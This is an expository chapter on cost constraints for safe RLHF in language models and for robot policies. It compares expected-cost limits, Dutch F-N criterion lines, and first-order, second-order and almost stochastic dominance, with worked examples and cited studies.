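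A broader comparison used two starting models. The cost model from Safe RLHF scored responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, judged responses to other harmful prompts.

| Starting model | Safety training | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
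| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Both Safe RLHF models had an average cost well below zero, yet by the cost model's scores, one of them gave an unsafe response to almost a quarter of the prompts. This is good evidence that a model can meet an average limit and still give many unsafe responses. The evidence for the rectified method is weaker because that method also reached a lower mean cost, especially with Llama. A lower cost limit for Safe RLHF might have narrowed the gap. With Alpaca, Peng and colleagues compared their method with a model that the Safe RLHF team had already released, so the two models may have differed in more than how their training treated negative costs.

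Lowering the limit on average cost does not always work in practice, because training can fail to meet the lower limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the same Llama model trained with Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed limits of −9 and −12, with one run for each limit.

Whether a method rectifies costs before or after averaging also matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalises the model only when its average cost exceeds the budget, using max(E[C] − d, 0). For Peng and colleagues' two responses, with costs of −10 and 5, this penalty is zero when the budget is zero. Rectifying each cost before averaging gives 2.5, so the safe response no longer cancels out the unsafe one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its method enforces safety only on average. Its costs run from 0 to 1, however, so a safe response can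 offset a harmful one only by having a cost below the budget.

The same paper found that the Safe RLHF cost model, which produced the scores behind these results, reacts strongly to alarming words. When a test prompt asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, the cost model classed a harmless reply that recommended calling a locksmith as unsafe. Some of the responses that Peng and colleagues counted as unsafe may therefore have been harmless. However, GPT-4o also rated the rectified models as safer, which is a partial check on these results.

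These percentages don't measure how severe the harm was, since an insult and instructions for making a weapon each count as one unsafe response. A cost model could score them differently, but its scores are learned from comparisons and have no natural unit of damage. Theoretical work also often assumes that costs are bounded. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), for instance, assumes that every response's cost lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. The results on safety compensation concern common failures and don't show how often an average limit would permit a rare and extreme one.

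### Later tests of language models

*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) tested the three models from successive rounds of Safe RLHF on 4,488 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It used equal numbers of prompts from 66 narrow categories and grouped the results into 16 broader ones.

MD-Judge, a language model trained to detect unsafe responses, classified the third-round model's responses as safe for 62.3 per cent of prompts about adult content and at least 94.5 per cent in every other category. The simple average over the 16 categories is 95.5 per cent, which obscures the low score on adult content. Tran and colleagues call this a "masking effect". The second-round model scored higher on adult content, at 77.9 per cent, but its responses were less helpful than the starting model's.

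The size of the weakness depends heavily on the judge. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, rated 92.6 per cent of the third-round model's responses on adult content as safe. Adult content was still the model's lowest-scoring category, but the gap was much smaller. The test also counted safe responses without measuring whether very negative costs elsewhere had offset the unsafe ones, so it supports the idea of safety compensation only indirectly.

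Other models are also commonly safer in some categories than in others. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the six best models had average safety scores above 83 per cent, but none responded safely to most of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. In *aiXamine* (2026), xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others, a gap that its successor partly closed. Neither study compared training methods. Their results support reporting each category separately, but also suggest that a category can be weak for reasons other than an expected-cost limit.

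In 2026, Chittepu and colleagues compared different limits directly by training the same small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, under each one, with three runs per method. Their cost model classified 93 per cent of responses as safe under Safe RLHF and 97 per cent under a constraint that gave extra weight to the worst tail of the cost distribution. Under other constraints on the distribution, the figure ranged from 88 to 96 per cent, so replacing the average-cost limit did not always improve safety.

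## First-order dominance and limits on accident frequency

A designer can exclude policies B and C by limiting the whole exceedance curve instead of only the area beneath it. The designer chooses a fixed distribution of costs as a benchmark and requires that the policy be no more likely than the benchmark to exceed each level of cost. Economists and statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. Safety regulators apply much the same test to chemical plants and fuel stations when they limit how often accidents may kill a given number of people.

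### Comparing two exceedance curves

Let C be the cost of an episode under the policy and Y the cost under the benchmark. The policy first-order dominates the benchmark if

P(C > t) ≤ P(Y > t) for every level t

On a graph, the policy's exceedance curve never rises above the benchmark's. Textbooks usually state the definition for gains, where higher is better, so their inequality is reversed.

Suppose that a new robot and a benchmark robot have these costs:

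| Cost t | Benchmark: probability of t | New robot: probability of t | Benchmark: probability of more than t | New robot: probability of more than t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The new robot dominates the benchmark because its probability in the last column is never higher than the benchmark's. Equivalently, when each robot's episodes are ranked from lowest to highest cost and paired by rank, the new robot's cost is never higher than the benchmark's. Both robots have a cost of 0 in the lowest 50% of episodes. In the next 10%, the new robot's cost is 0 and the benchmark's is 20. Both have a cost of 20 in the next 20%. In the 10% after that, the new robot's cost is 20 and the benchmark's is 100, and in the last 10% both have a cost of 100.

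Such a pairing exists exactly when the policy dominates the benchmark. If the policy's cost is never higher than the benchmark's in any pair, then whenever the policy's cost exceeds t, the benchmark's does too, so the policy cannot exceed t more often. However, the pairs match episodes by rank, so paired episodes may occur in different circumstances. A robot that breaks things only in the rain can dominate one that breaks things only in dry weather, even though it is the worse choice on a wet day.

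Dominance also has a meaning for people who disagree about how bad different harms are. A disutility function, u, assigns a badness to each cost and never falls as the cost rises. If the policy never costs more than its partner, it never has a higher disutility either, so its expected disutility is no higher than the benchmark's. The converse holds as well. Take a function that equals 0 for costs up to t and 1 above t. Its expected value is the probability of exceeding t, so if the policy does at least as well on every function of this kind, its exceedance curve is nowhere above the benchmark's. First-order dominance is therefore equivalent to

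E[u(C)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every non-decreasing u

One person may think a fire is a thousand times as bad as a broken window, and another may think it is a million times as bad. Both can accept a policy that passes the test, as long as they agree that more damage is never better.

Requiring this agreement leaves many policies unranked, so the order is partial. Policy B is more likely than policy C to exceed any given cost below 1,000, but C is more likely to exceed any given cost from 1,000 up to 10,000,000. The curves cross, so neither policy dominates the other. Failing the test shows only that someone with a non-decreasing disutility could reasonably prefer the benchmark, not that the policy is worse.

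### The choice of benchmark

The benchmark could be the system that the agent will replace, a trained human doing the same job, or, as in some recent training methods, an earlier version of a language model. A policy that passes is no more likely than the benchmark to exceed any given cost, but it can still be dangerous if the benchmark is. If the robot in use follows policy B, a new robot that also breaks a window on one trip in a hundred will pass. Policy A will fail because it always costs more than 5, while B does so on only one trip in a hundred.

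First-order dominance is much stricter than a limit on the mean. Suppose that costs are never negative and that the policy and the benchmark have the same finite mean. Since a mean is the area under an exceedance curve,

∫ [P(Y > t) − P(C > t)] dt = E[Y] − E[C] = 0

If the policy dominates the benchmark, the difference in brackets is never negative, so it must be zero everywhere and the two distributions must be identical. (A gap at any one level would extend over some interval above it and make the area positive.)

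A policy whose distribution differs from the benchmark's can therefore pass only if its mean is lower. So a mean-preserving spread of the benchmark, which moves probability outward to better and worse outcomes without changing the mean, always fails, although an expected-cost limit allows it.

With policy A as the benchmark, the cost is 10 every time, and a policy passes only if it never costs more than 10:

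| Policy | Mean cost | Probability of a cost above 10 | Dominates A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.01 | No |
| C | 10 | 0.000001 | No |
| D | 1.01 | 0.001 | No |

The test excludes the broken windows and the fires, but it also excludes policy D, whose mean cost is about a tenth of A's. D fails because it does 11 dollars of damage on one trip in a thousand. If a customer will cancel the contract over any damage above 10 dollars, A is the better policy. For most other purposes D is clearly safer, and a rule that rejects it is too strict.

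A slightly looser benchmark, which costs 10 on 99 per cent of trips and 20 on the remaining 1 per cent, avoids this. Policy D now passes because it exceeds 10 less often than the benchmark and never exceeds 20. Policies B and C still fail because both sometimes cost more than 20. The designer therefore mainly has to decide how much probability to allow at each level of the tail. The designer can simply draw the benchmark's curve, since no real system needs to have that distribution.

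### Limits on the frequency of fatal accidents

Regulators of hazardous industries draw such curves for deaths. An F-N curve shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill n or more people. As TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains, a criterion line puts a ceiling on this curve:

F(n) ≤ K / n^α for every n

K, which engineers often write as C, is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death. The exponent α determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Engineers plot the limit on logarithmic scales, where it is a straight line with steepness α.

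The Dutch rule for hazardous installations has K = 0.001 per year and α = 2. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, report that the government first developed it for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas. It later extended the rule to all sites covered by the Seveso directives, the European Union's laws on major industrial accidents. The limits for one installation are:

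| Deaths | Permitted frequency per year | Equivalent to once in | Expected deaths per year if every accident is this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.001 |
| 10 or more | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 or more | 0.0000001 | 10 million years | 0.00001 |

With a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare. With a slope of 1, it would need to be only ten times as rare, and the last column would have the same number in every row. Engineers call a slope of 1 risk-neutral and a slope of 2 risk-averse, because a slope of 2 permits fewer expected deaths from larger accidents.

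The Netherlands also limits the risk to each individual, but Jonkman and colleagues point out that this limit cannot prevent large accidents. Everyone near a plant may have a very low yearly chance of dying, even though a single explosion could kill hundreds of them.

The Dutch line also limits average deaths. The sum of F(n) over every n is the expected number of deaths per year, so a compliant site can have at most 0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.0016. If regulators limited only this average, they would permit an accident with 100 deaths about 160 times as often as the line does. A line with a slope of 1 doesn't limit the average unless it has a cut-off at some maximum number of deaths, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

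### Frequencies and probabilities

A criterion line has the same form as a first-order constraint, but it limits a frequency rather than a probability. A frequency is the expected number of accidents per year, so it can be greater than 1. The fleet that follows policy C for ten million trips a year, for example, has ten fires a year on average. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate f, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−f). For a frequency of 0.001 this probability is 0.0009995, so the two are nearly equal for the rare accidents that the Dutch line permits.

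An F-N curve also counts each accident separately. If ten accidents in a year kill one person each, ten people die, but none of the accidents counts as one with ten or more deaths. A site with frequent small accidents could therefore stay under the line even though its yearly death toll is often high.

Frequencies also depend on the amount of activity. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through technical failure. A thousand such cars cause 0.01 deaths a year, and ten million cause 100, though no single car has become more dangerous. A limit for each installation has the same weakness, because the total risk grows with the number of installations.

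One remedy is to start from a national limit and divide it up. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal to cap the expected number of deaths per year plus three times its standard deviation. Suppose that there are 1,000 independent sites, that each has a yearly probability p of an accident killing n people, and that the cap is 3. The standard deviation of the national total is about n√(1000p). If large accidents are rare enough for the mean to be negligible beside it, the requirement becomes

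3n√(1000p) ≤ 3, or p ≤ 0.001 / n²

This is the Dutch line. Its slope is 2 because the standard deviation is proportional to the number of deaths, n, but only to the square root of the probability, p. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times less likely. With more sites, the limit for each would have to be lower.

### Evans and Verlander's objections

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion FN‐lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

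The unreasonable conclusions arise because the verdict depends only on the point where a site's curve is highest relative to the line. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* illustrates this with a line of 0.01/n. A site that just meets this limit and can have accidents of only one size has 0.01 expected deaths per year, whatever that size is. A site whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000 also just meets the limit, but it has 0.075 expected deaths per year. A more dangerous site can even pass while a safer one fails. If a site's only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.00011, the site fails with 0.011 expected deaths per year, while the site with 0.075 passes. Policy D fails against benchmark A for the same reason.

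The charge of inconsistency arises when regulators combine two systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with a line that limits accidents with n or more deaths to 1/n per year. One system has 0.1 accidents per year, each with 10 deaths, and the other has 0.01 per year, each with 100 deaths. Both are exactly at the limit. Together they should have twice the allowance, 2/n, and again be exactly at the limit. But the pair has 0.11 accidents per year with 10 or more deaths, against an allowance of 0.2, so it reaches only 55 per cent of the limit at 10 deaths and 50 per cent at 100.

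If both frequencies rise by half, each system is 50 per cent over its limit, yet the pair is at 82.5 per cent of the joint limit and passes. A company could get two unacceptable plants approved by presenting them as one. Grouping never makes acceptable systems fail, because if each is within its own limit, the pair is within the sum of the limits. A regulator can therefore avoid unsafe approvals by applying the line to each plant separately, although this does not resolve the objection that the same risks get different verdicts depending on how they are grouped.

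Evans and Verlander instead propose minimising expected disutility, an approach they take from statistical decision theory. The regulator gives each size of accident a disutility, multiplies it by the frequency of accidents of exactly that size, and adds up the results. Totals for separate plants can be added together, so it makes no difference how the regulator groups the plants. This method can also express an aversion to large accidents. If disutility is the number of deaths, both systems in the example score 1. If it is the square of the number of deaths, the system with the smaller accidents scores 10 and the one with the larger accidents scores 100.

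### What a line has in its favour

The regulator must then choose the disutility function, and people may never agree on one. With a criterion line, they need to agree only on how often accidents of each size may happen. By the equivalence for first-order dominance, a site whose curve lies under the line has an expected disutility no higher than that of an imaginary site whose curve follows the line exactly, for every non-decreasing disutility function.

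That still involves a judgement about large accidents, and Høj argues that people may not realise how extreme it is. For accidents of a single size, a line with slope α is equivalent to a limit on expected disutility in which an accident with n deaths counts as n^α. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 implies a value of 700 million per death in an accident that kills 100. An accident that kills 1,000 would count as a loss of 7 trillion francs, when the world's yearly output was below 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage from large accidents instead of using the slope to represent it. His calculation is a good reason to choose the slope carefully, but a weaker reason to abandon lines, since a regulator can choose a gentler slope.

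A line is also easy to publish and read. *Societal risk criteria*, by the consultancy Risktec, acknowledges that F-N criteria have drawbacks but says they clearly show how accident frequency relates to size. British guidance on nuclear risk was also meant to be public. The inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, "formulate and publish" guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so.

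In the Netherlands, however, an evaluation found that the F-N curve did not fit the way officials and citizens see risk (Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid*, 2020). The limit line was never a strict legal limit. Authorities could approve a site that exceeded it if they gave reasons, and they also had to justify approving a site below it. Jonkman and colleagues report that estimates of industrial risk could vary by orders of magnitude with the model and the engineer's judgement, so the government prescribed a single model.

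The Dutch planning law that took effect in 2024 no longer prescribes the calculated curve, though authorities must still consider the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people, as *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains. The law introduces "attention areas", zones around a site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. *Land-use planning around Seveso sites in the Netherlands* (Marroni, Casson Moreno and Landucci, 2026) assessed combining these zones with the limits on individual risk. The two criteria restricted land use to a similar extent for fires and explosions, but the zones made the restrictions much larger for toxic releases. Some authorities have kept the line. Under the rules in Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Overzicht verschillen huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*, a project that exceeds the line must meet extra requirements,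 and if these do not bring the risk below it, the province's executive decides whether the project should go ahead.

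## Mean-preserving spreads and second-order dominance

First-order dominance does not rank policies B and C against each other, because B is more likely to do some damage and C is more likely to do enormous damage. Someone who cared only about how many trips go perfectly could prefer C. But most people responsible for safety would say that a dollar of damage matters at least as much in a disaster as in a minor accident. Second-order dominance adds this assumption and ranks A above B and B above C. It builds on an operation economists call a mean-preserving spread.

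### Moving probability outward

A mean-preserving spread moves probability from a middle cost to a lower cost and a higher one, in proportions that leave the mean unchanged. Policy A costs 10 on every trip. Policy B is a spread of A that costs nothing on 99 of every 100 trips and 1,000 on the other. Policy C is a spread of B in which 9,999 of every 10,000 trips that cost 1,000 under B cost nothing, and the other costs 10,000,000. The example from Tetteh and Fleming, which costs 100 in one episode in ten and otherwise nothing, is a spread of A, and B is a spread of it.

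A spread never changes the mean, so if a policy meets an expected-cost limit, every spread of it meets the limit too.

In their paper *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) asked when one random quantity is riskier than another. They considered four answers and proved that three of them agree. For two cost distributions with the same mean, the following statements are equivalent:

- A sequence of spreads turns the first distribution into the second.
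- The second distribution is the first plus noise, and the noise averages zero whatever the first cost was.
- Every risk-averse judge finds the second distribution at least as bad as the first.

Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote about gains, for which a risk-averse person has a concave utility function, where each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. The counterpart for costs is a convex disutility function, where each extra dollar of damage adds at least as much disutility as the one before.

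The noise that turns A into B is −10 with probability 0.99 and +990 with probability 0.01. The noise that turns B into C applies only to trips that cost 1,000, and is −1,000 with probability 0.9999 and +9,999,000 with probability 0.0001. Both noises average zero.

The equivalence holds because each condition implies the next, and the last implies the first. A spread adds noise, because it replaces a middle cost with a gamble that has the same average. A convex disutility curve lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points, so a gamble is at least as bad as its average, and adding such noise never lowers expected disutility. Finally, if every risk-averse judge finds the second distribution at least as bad as the first, spreads can turn the first into the second.

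The last step took more than fifty years to correct. According to Abe (2024), *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, economists found an error in the original proof in the 1990s, and Deb and Seo showed in 2011 that the original claim was false. Rothschild and Stiglitz had defined a single spread as a move outward from two different middle outcomes. Policy A has only one outcome, so no such spread can start from it. The theorem holds if a spread may start from a single outcome, as in the definition above. Abe gives a simple way to construct the sequence, using only outcomes that occur in one of the two distributions.

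The noise condition can be awkward to check because it concerns the average change at each exact cost. Suppose a software update changes a robot's cost per episode from 5 or 15, equally likely, to 0 or 20, by subtracting 5 from the low cost and adding 5 to the high one. The result is a spread, but the average change is not zero at either original cost. Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, prove that a weaker condition is enough for a spread. The average change must be zero over all episodes and, for every x, must not be negative over the episodes that originally cost x or more. The update meets this condition because the average change is zero over all episodes and +5 over the half that originally cost 15.

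### Spreads that make accidents rarer

The spread from B to C reduces accidents from one in a hundred trips to one in a million. An engineer who counted accidents without measuring their size would record a 10,000-fold improvement.

Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, uses a similar case to argue that aversion to every spread may be too strong a requirement. Cohen changes a gamble that has 1,000 equally likely states. In 996 of them, a gain or loss of 1,000 becomes zero. In one other state, zero becomes a loss of 2 million, and in another, zero becomes a gain of 2 million. The new gamble is a spread of the old one, although the outcomes in almost every state have moved towards the mean. Cohen suggests that many people who dislike risk would still choose the new gamble.

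Someone who prefers a sure amount to every gamble with the same mean, but accepts some mean-preserving spreads, can't be maximising expected utility. Other theories of choice allow this combination. The agreement of "every risk-averse judge" therefore covers only judges who weight each outcome's badness by its probability. This is a mild restriction for a safety rule, because in the cases Cohen describes, people accept a larger chance of ruin in exchange for fewer small losses. A designer who wants to exclude policy C has reason to adopt expected utility.

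### Why variance is not enough

The fourth answer that Rothschild and Stiglitz considered was variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Variance is easy to compute, and adding a limit on it to the limit on the mean might seem enough to exclude spreads. But two policies can have the same mean and almost the same variance with very different worst cases:

| | Fair coin | Rare accident |
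|---|---|---|
| Usual cost | 0 or 20, equally likely | 9.90 |
| Accident | None | 1,009.90 with probability one in 10,000 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 100 | 99.99 |

The rare accident has slightly lower variance than the coin, so a rule that minimized variance would choose it. Risk-averse judges would disagree about the two policies. One who minds only damage above 20 would choose the coin, which never exceeds that level. One who minds only damage above 10 would choose the rare accident, because its average excess over 10 is about 0.1, compared with 5 for the coin. Neither policy is a mean-preserving spread of the other, and comparing their variances does not reveal this disagreement.

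A mean-preserving spread of a gamble has at least as high a variance as the original, but one gamble can have a higher variance than another with the same mean without being a spread of it. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that ranking equal-mean gambles by variance always agrees with ranking them by expected utility only if the utility function is quadratic.

Variance also counts unusually low costs as risk. If the cost of half of policy A's trips fell to 0 and the rest stayed at 10, its variance would rise from 0 to 25, although no trip would be worse.

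A variance limit restricts disasters more tightly than a limit on the mean. A disaster with damage s, where s is far above the mean, adds about s² times its probability to the variance. A variance limit of 100 therefore allows a fire with damage of 10,000,000 a probability of at most about one in a trillion, compared with one in a million under a mean limit of 10. The permitted probability falls with the square of the damage, as it does under the Dutch line for fatal accidents, but there is still no upper limit on the damage itself.

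### Expected excess at every level

Second-order dominance replaces the single number with a curve. The expected excess over a level η is the mean of max(C − η, 0), which counts only the part of each cost above η. It equals the area under the exceedance curve to the right of η. A policy second-order dominates a benchmark Y if

E[max(C − η, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − η, 0)] for every level η

Insurers call this relation the stop-loss order. Under a stop-loss contract, the customer pays for losses up to an agreed amount, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest. As *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (2026) explains, the expected excess is the pure premium for such a contract, the price that covers the average payout. A policy dominates the benchmark if its pure premium is no higher than the benchmark's at every deductible.

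The four example policies have these expected excesses:

| Level η | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 9 | 9.99 | 9.999999 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.99999 | 0.001 |
| 11 | 0 | 9.89 | 9.999989 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 9.999 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because these costs are never negative, the first row gives the means. The curves for A, B and C start at the same height and fall to zero at 10, 1,000 and 10,000,000 respectively. A therefore dominates B, and B dominates C. When a distribution has the same mean as the benchmark, it dominates the benchmark in the second order exactly when the benchmark is a mean-preserving spread of it.

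D also has second-order dominance over B. First-order dominance does not rank this pair, because D always does at least a dollar of damage and B usually does none. Second-order dominance lets D's lower excess at higher levels compensate for this. *Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Elastic Shape Optimization* (2016) explains that, in general, a policy may exceed some level more often than the benchmark if it compensates above that level.

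Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, note that a designer only has to check levels within the range of costs that the benchmark can produce. If the benchmark has finitely many possible costs, it is enough to check those costs. Between two neighbouring costs, the benchmark's excess curve is a straight line and the policy's curve is convex, so if the policy's curve is no higher at both ends, it is no higher in between.

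### Why the equivalent definitions agree

Like first-order dominance, second-order dominance means that people with different values all find the policy at least as good as the benchmark, but it covers a smaller group of people. It holds exactly when expected disutility is no higher under the policy than under the benchmark for every non-decreasing convex disutility function.

The hinge functions max(c − η, 0) are themselves convex disutilities, so if all judges agree, the excess curves must be in the right order. The converse holds because any convex function is a straight line plus a mixture of these hinges with non-negative weights. *The sharp one-dimensional convex sub-Gaussian comparison constant* (2026) gives a short proof. For example, a judge who counts each dollar of damage once up to 100 and three times beyond it has the disutility c + 2 × max(c − 100, 0). Its expected value is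 the mean plus twice the expected excess over 100, so if the policy has the lower mean and the lower excess, it also has the lower expected disutility.

Dominance is also equivalent to a comparison of tail averages. The policy dominates exactly when its CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, is no higher than the benchmark's at every α. Guan and colleagues use this fact as the basis of their proof. It rests on an inequality that holds for every level η:

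α × CVaR ≤ α × η + E[max(C − η, 0)]

The left side is the contribution of the worst fraction α of episodes to the mean. Each of those episodes has a cost of at most η plus its excess over η, so the left side can't be larger than the right. The two sides are equal when η is the level that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. We can set η to that level for the benchmark. If the policy's expected excess over η is no higher than the benchmark's, its right side is no higher either, so its CVaR can't be higher.

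For the converse, let p be the probability that the policy's cost exceeds η. The policy's expected excess over η equals p × (CVaR_p − η), where CVaR_p is its CVaR at level p. If the policy's CVaR_p is no higher than the benchmark's, this product is no higher than the benchmark's p × (CVaR_p − η). By the inequality, the benchmark's product is at most its expected excess, so the policy's expected excess is no higher than the benchmark's.

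A policy dominates its benchmark exactly when the benchmark's cost distribution can be obtained from the policy's by raising some costs and then applying a mean-preserving spread. *Separation Theorems for Increasing Convex and Weak 3-Convex Orders* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this theorem and gives a new proof that the two changes can also be made in the opposite order.

For example, policy D, with a mean cost of 1.01, can be turned into policy B, with a mean cost of 10, in two steps. The first step raises D's usual cost from 1 to about 9.999 and leaves its rare cost at 11. This brings the mean to 10 and lowers no trip's cost, so it is a first-order worsening. The second step replaces each cost with a gamble between 0 and 1,000 that has the same average, which gives policy B.

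The same construction works in general. We raise every cost below some floor to that floor, choosing the floor so that the mean equals the benchmark's. At thresholds η above the floor, the expected excess is unchanged, so it is still no higher than the benchmark's. At thresholds below the floor, the expected excess is the mean minus η, which is the lowest value that any distribution with that mean can have. The new excess curve is therefore nowhere above the benchmark's, and since the means are equal, the benchmark is a mean-preserving spread of the new distribution.

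### The sign error

Most textbooks define second-order dominance for gains: X dominates Y if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every non-decreasing concave utility function u. To apply this definition to costs, one treats each cost c as a gain of −c, which turns the concave utility function u into the convex disutility function −u(−c). *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) gives this conversion.

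The tempting shortcut is to keep the concave functions and merely reverse the inequality, since lower costs are better. For first-order dominance this works, because the condition covers all non-decreasing functions and changing both signs gives the same set back. For second-order dominance it produces a different test:

E[u(C)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every non-decreasing concave u

A concave disutility treats each extra dollar of damage as mattering less than the one before. A judge with such a disutility prefers one large disaster to many small harms with the same total. The building blocks are now functions of the form min(c, η), which count damage only up to η and ignore the rest. With these, the policies have the following expected costs:

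| Damage counted up to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

B and C both pass the mistaken test when A is the benchmark, and C passes but A fails when B is the benchmark. Expected damage capped at η equals the mean minus the expected excess over η, so the mistaken test reverses the correct ranking among policies with equal means. It approves every mean-preserving spread of the benchmark and is therefore worse than a limit on the mean, which ranks A and C equally.

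The terminology makes this mistake easier to make. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) defines both orders and, like many papers, gives the name "second-order stochastic dominance" to the concave one. A reader who wants costs to be "less than" the benchmark's in second-order dominance would pick the wrong definition. Haskell and Jain develop most of their theory for rewards and remark that the increasing convex order should be used for costs instead. Software can be tested for this error by submitting policy B with a guaranteed cost of 10 as the benchmark, since a correct implementation rejects B.

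A measure can also favour spreads without involving concave functions. Chittepu and colleagues want a language model's costs to first-order dominate those of a reference model, so they compare the two distributions quantile by quantile. Their training constraint requires the sum of the quantiles' improvements to reach a minimum, but it does not subtract any deterioration. They acknowledge that their measure does not by itself certify dominance. With policy A as the reference, D scores 8.991, B scores 9.9 and C scores 9.99999. The fire barely affects C's score because it occupies a millionth of the distribution and counts as zero improvement there. Requiring the sum of the deteriorations to be small would instead push the model towards dominance, as intended.

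### What the benchmark's maximum forbids

With A as the benchmark, second-order dominance excludes B, C and D. First-order dominance also excludes D. D fails the second-order condition at η = 10, where A's expected excess is zero, so the policy's must also be zero, but D's is 0.001.

The same holds for any benchmark that never exceeds some cost b. Its expected excess over b is zero, so a policy can match it only by never exceeding b either. D would fail even if its usual cost were zero, because a violation can be offset only at higher cost levels, where the benchmark has no excess to reduce. When the benchmark is a single fixed cost, first- and second-order dominance both amount to a strict cap at that cost.

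A designer may want such a cap, but it is demanding. Testing cannot show that an event has a probability of exactly zero, and a policy that exceeds the cap by a cent on one trip in a billion fails in the same way as policy C.

Second-order dominance can also be too lenient when disutility is not convex in cost. Suppose someone dies whenever the cost exceeds 50, and further damage makes no difference. A benchmark costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. A policy that costs 60 with probability 0.015 and otherwise nothing second-order dominates it, since the policy's mean cost is 0.9 instead of 1 and its expected excess is lower at every level up to 100. But someone dies on 15 trips in 1,000 under the policy, compared with 10 under the benchmark. The disutility here is a step function, which is not convex, and a first-order test would reject the policy.

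The ranking also depends on the scale of measurement. First-order dominance is unaffected by any change of scale that keeps costs in the same order, but second-order dominance can change. If a designer recorded damage by its order of magnitude, a broken window would score 3 and a burnt building 7. B would have the higher mean, 0.03 against C's 0.000007, but C would still have the higher excess above 3, so neither policy would dominate the other. Language models' cost scores have no natural unit, so second-order dominance on them excludes spreads of the score, which may not be spreads of the harm.

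### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed leaving "extreme" utility functions out when comparing gambles, so that tiny violations of dominance don't decide the result. They compared a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99, and otherwise nothing, with a certain payment of one dollar. Neither dominates the other in the first or second order, because a person with no use for more than one dollar would choose the certain payment, but Leshno and Levy doubted that any such person exists.

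Their first-order version measures how large the violation is. Translated to costs, the unfavourable area is the area between the two exceedance curves wherever the policy's curve is higher, and the favourable area is the area between them wherever it is lower. The policy almost dominates if the unfavourable area is at most a fraction ε of the two areas together, where ε is a number below 0.5 that the designer chooses. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls the smallest ε that a pair satisfies its minimum violation ratio. The ratios against benchmark A are:

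| Policy | Unfavourable area | Favourable area | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 9.99999 | 9.99999 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.001 | 8.991 | 0.00011 |
| A fire with probability one in ten billion, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 |

D now passes if ε is at least 0.00012. B and C fail for every permitted ε. The difference between the favourable and unfavourable areas is the difference in means, so any policy with the same mean as the benchmark has a ratio of exactly 0.5, unless the two distributions are identical.

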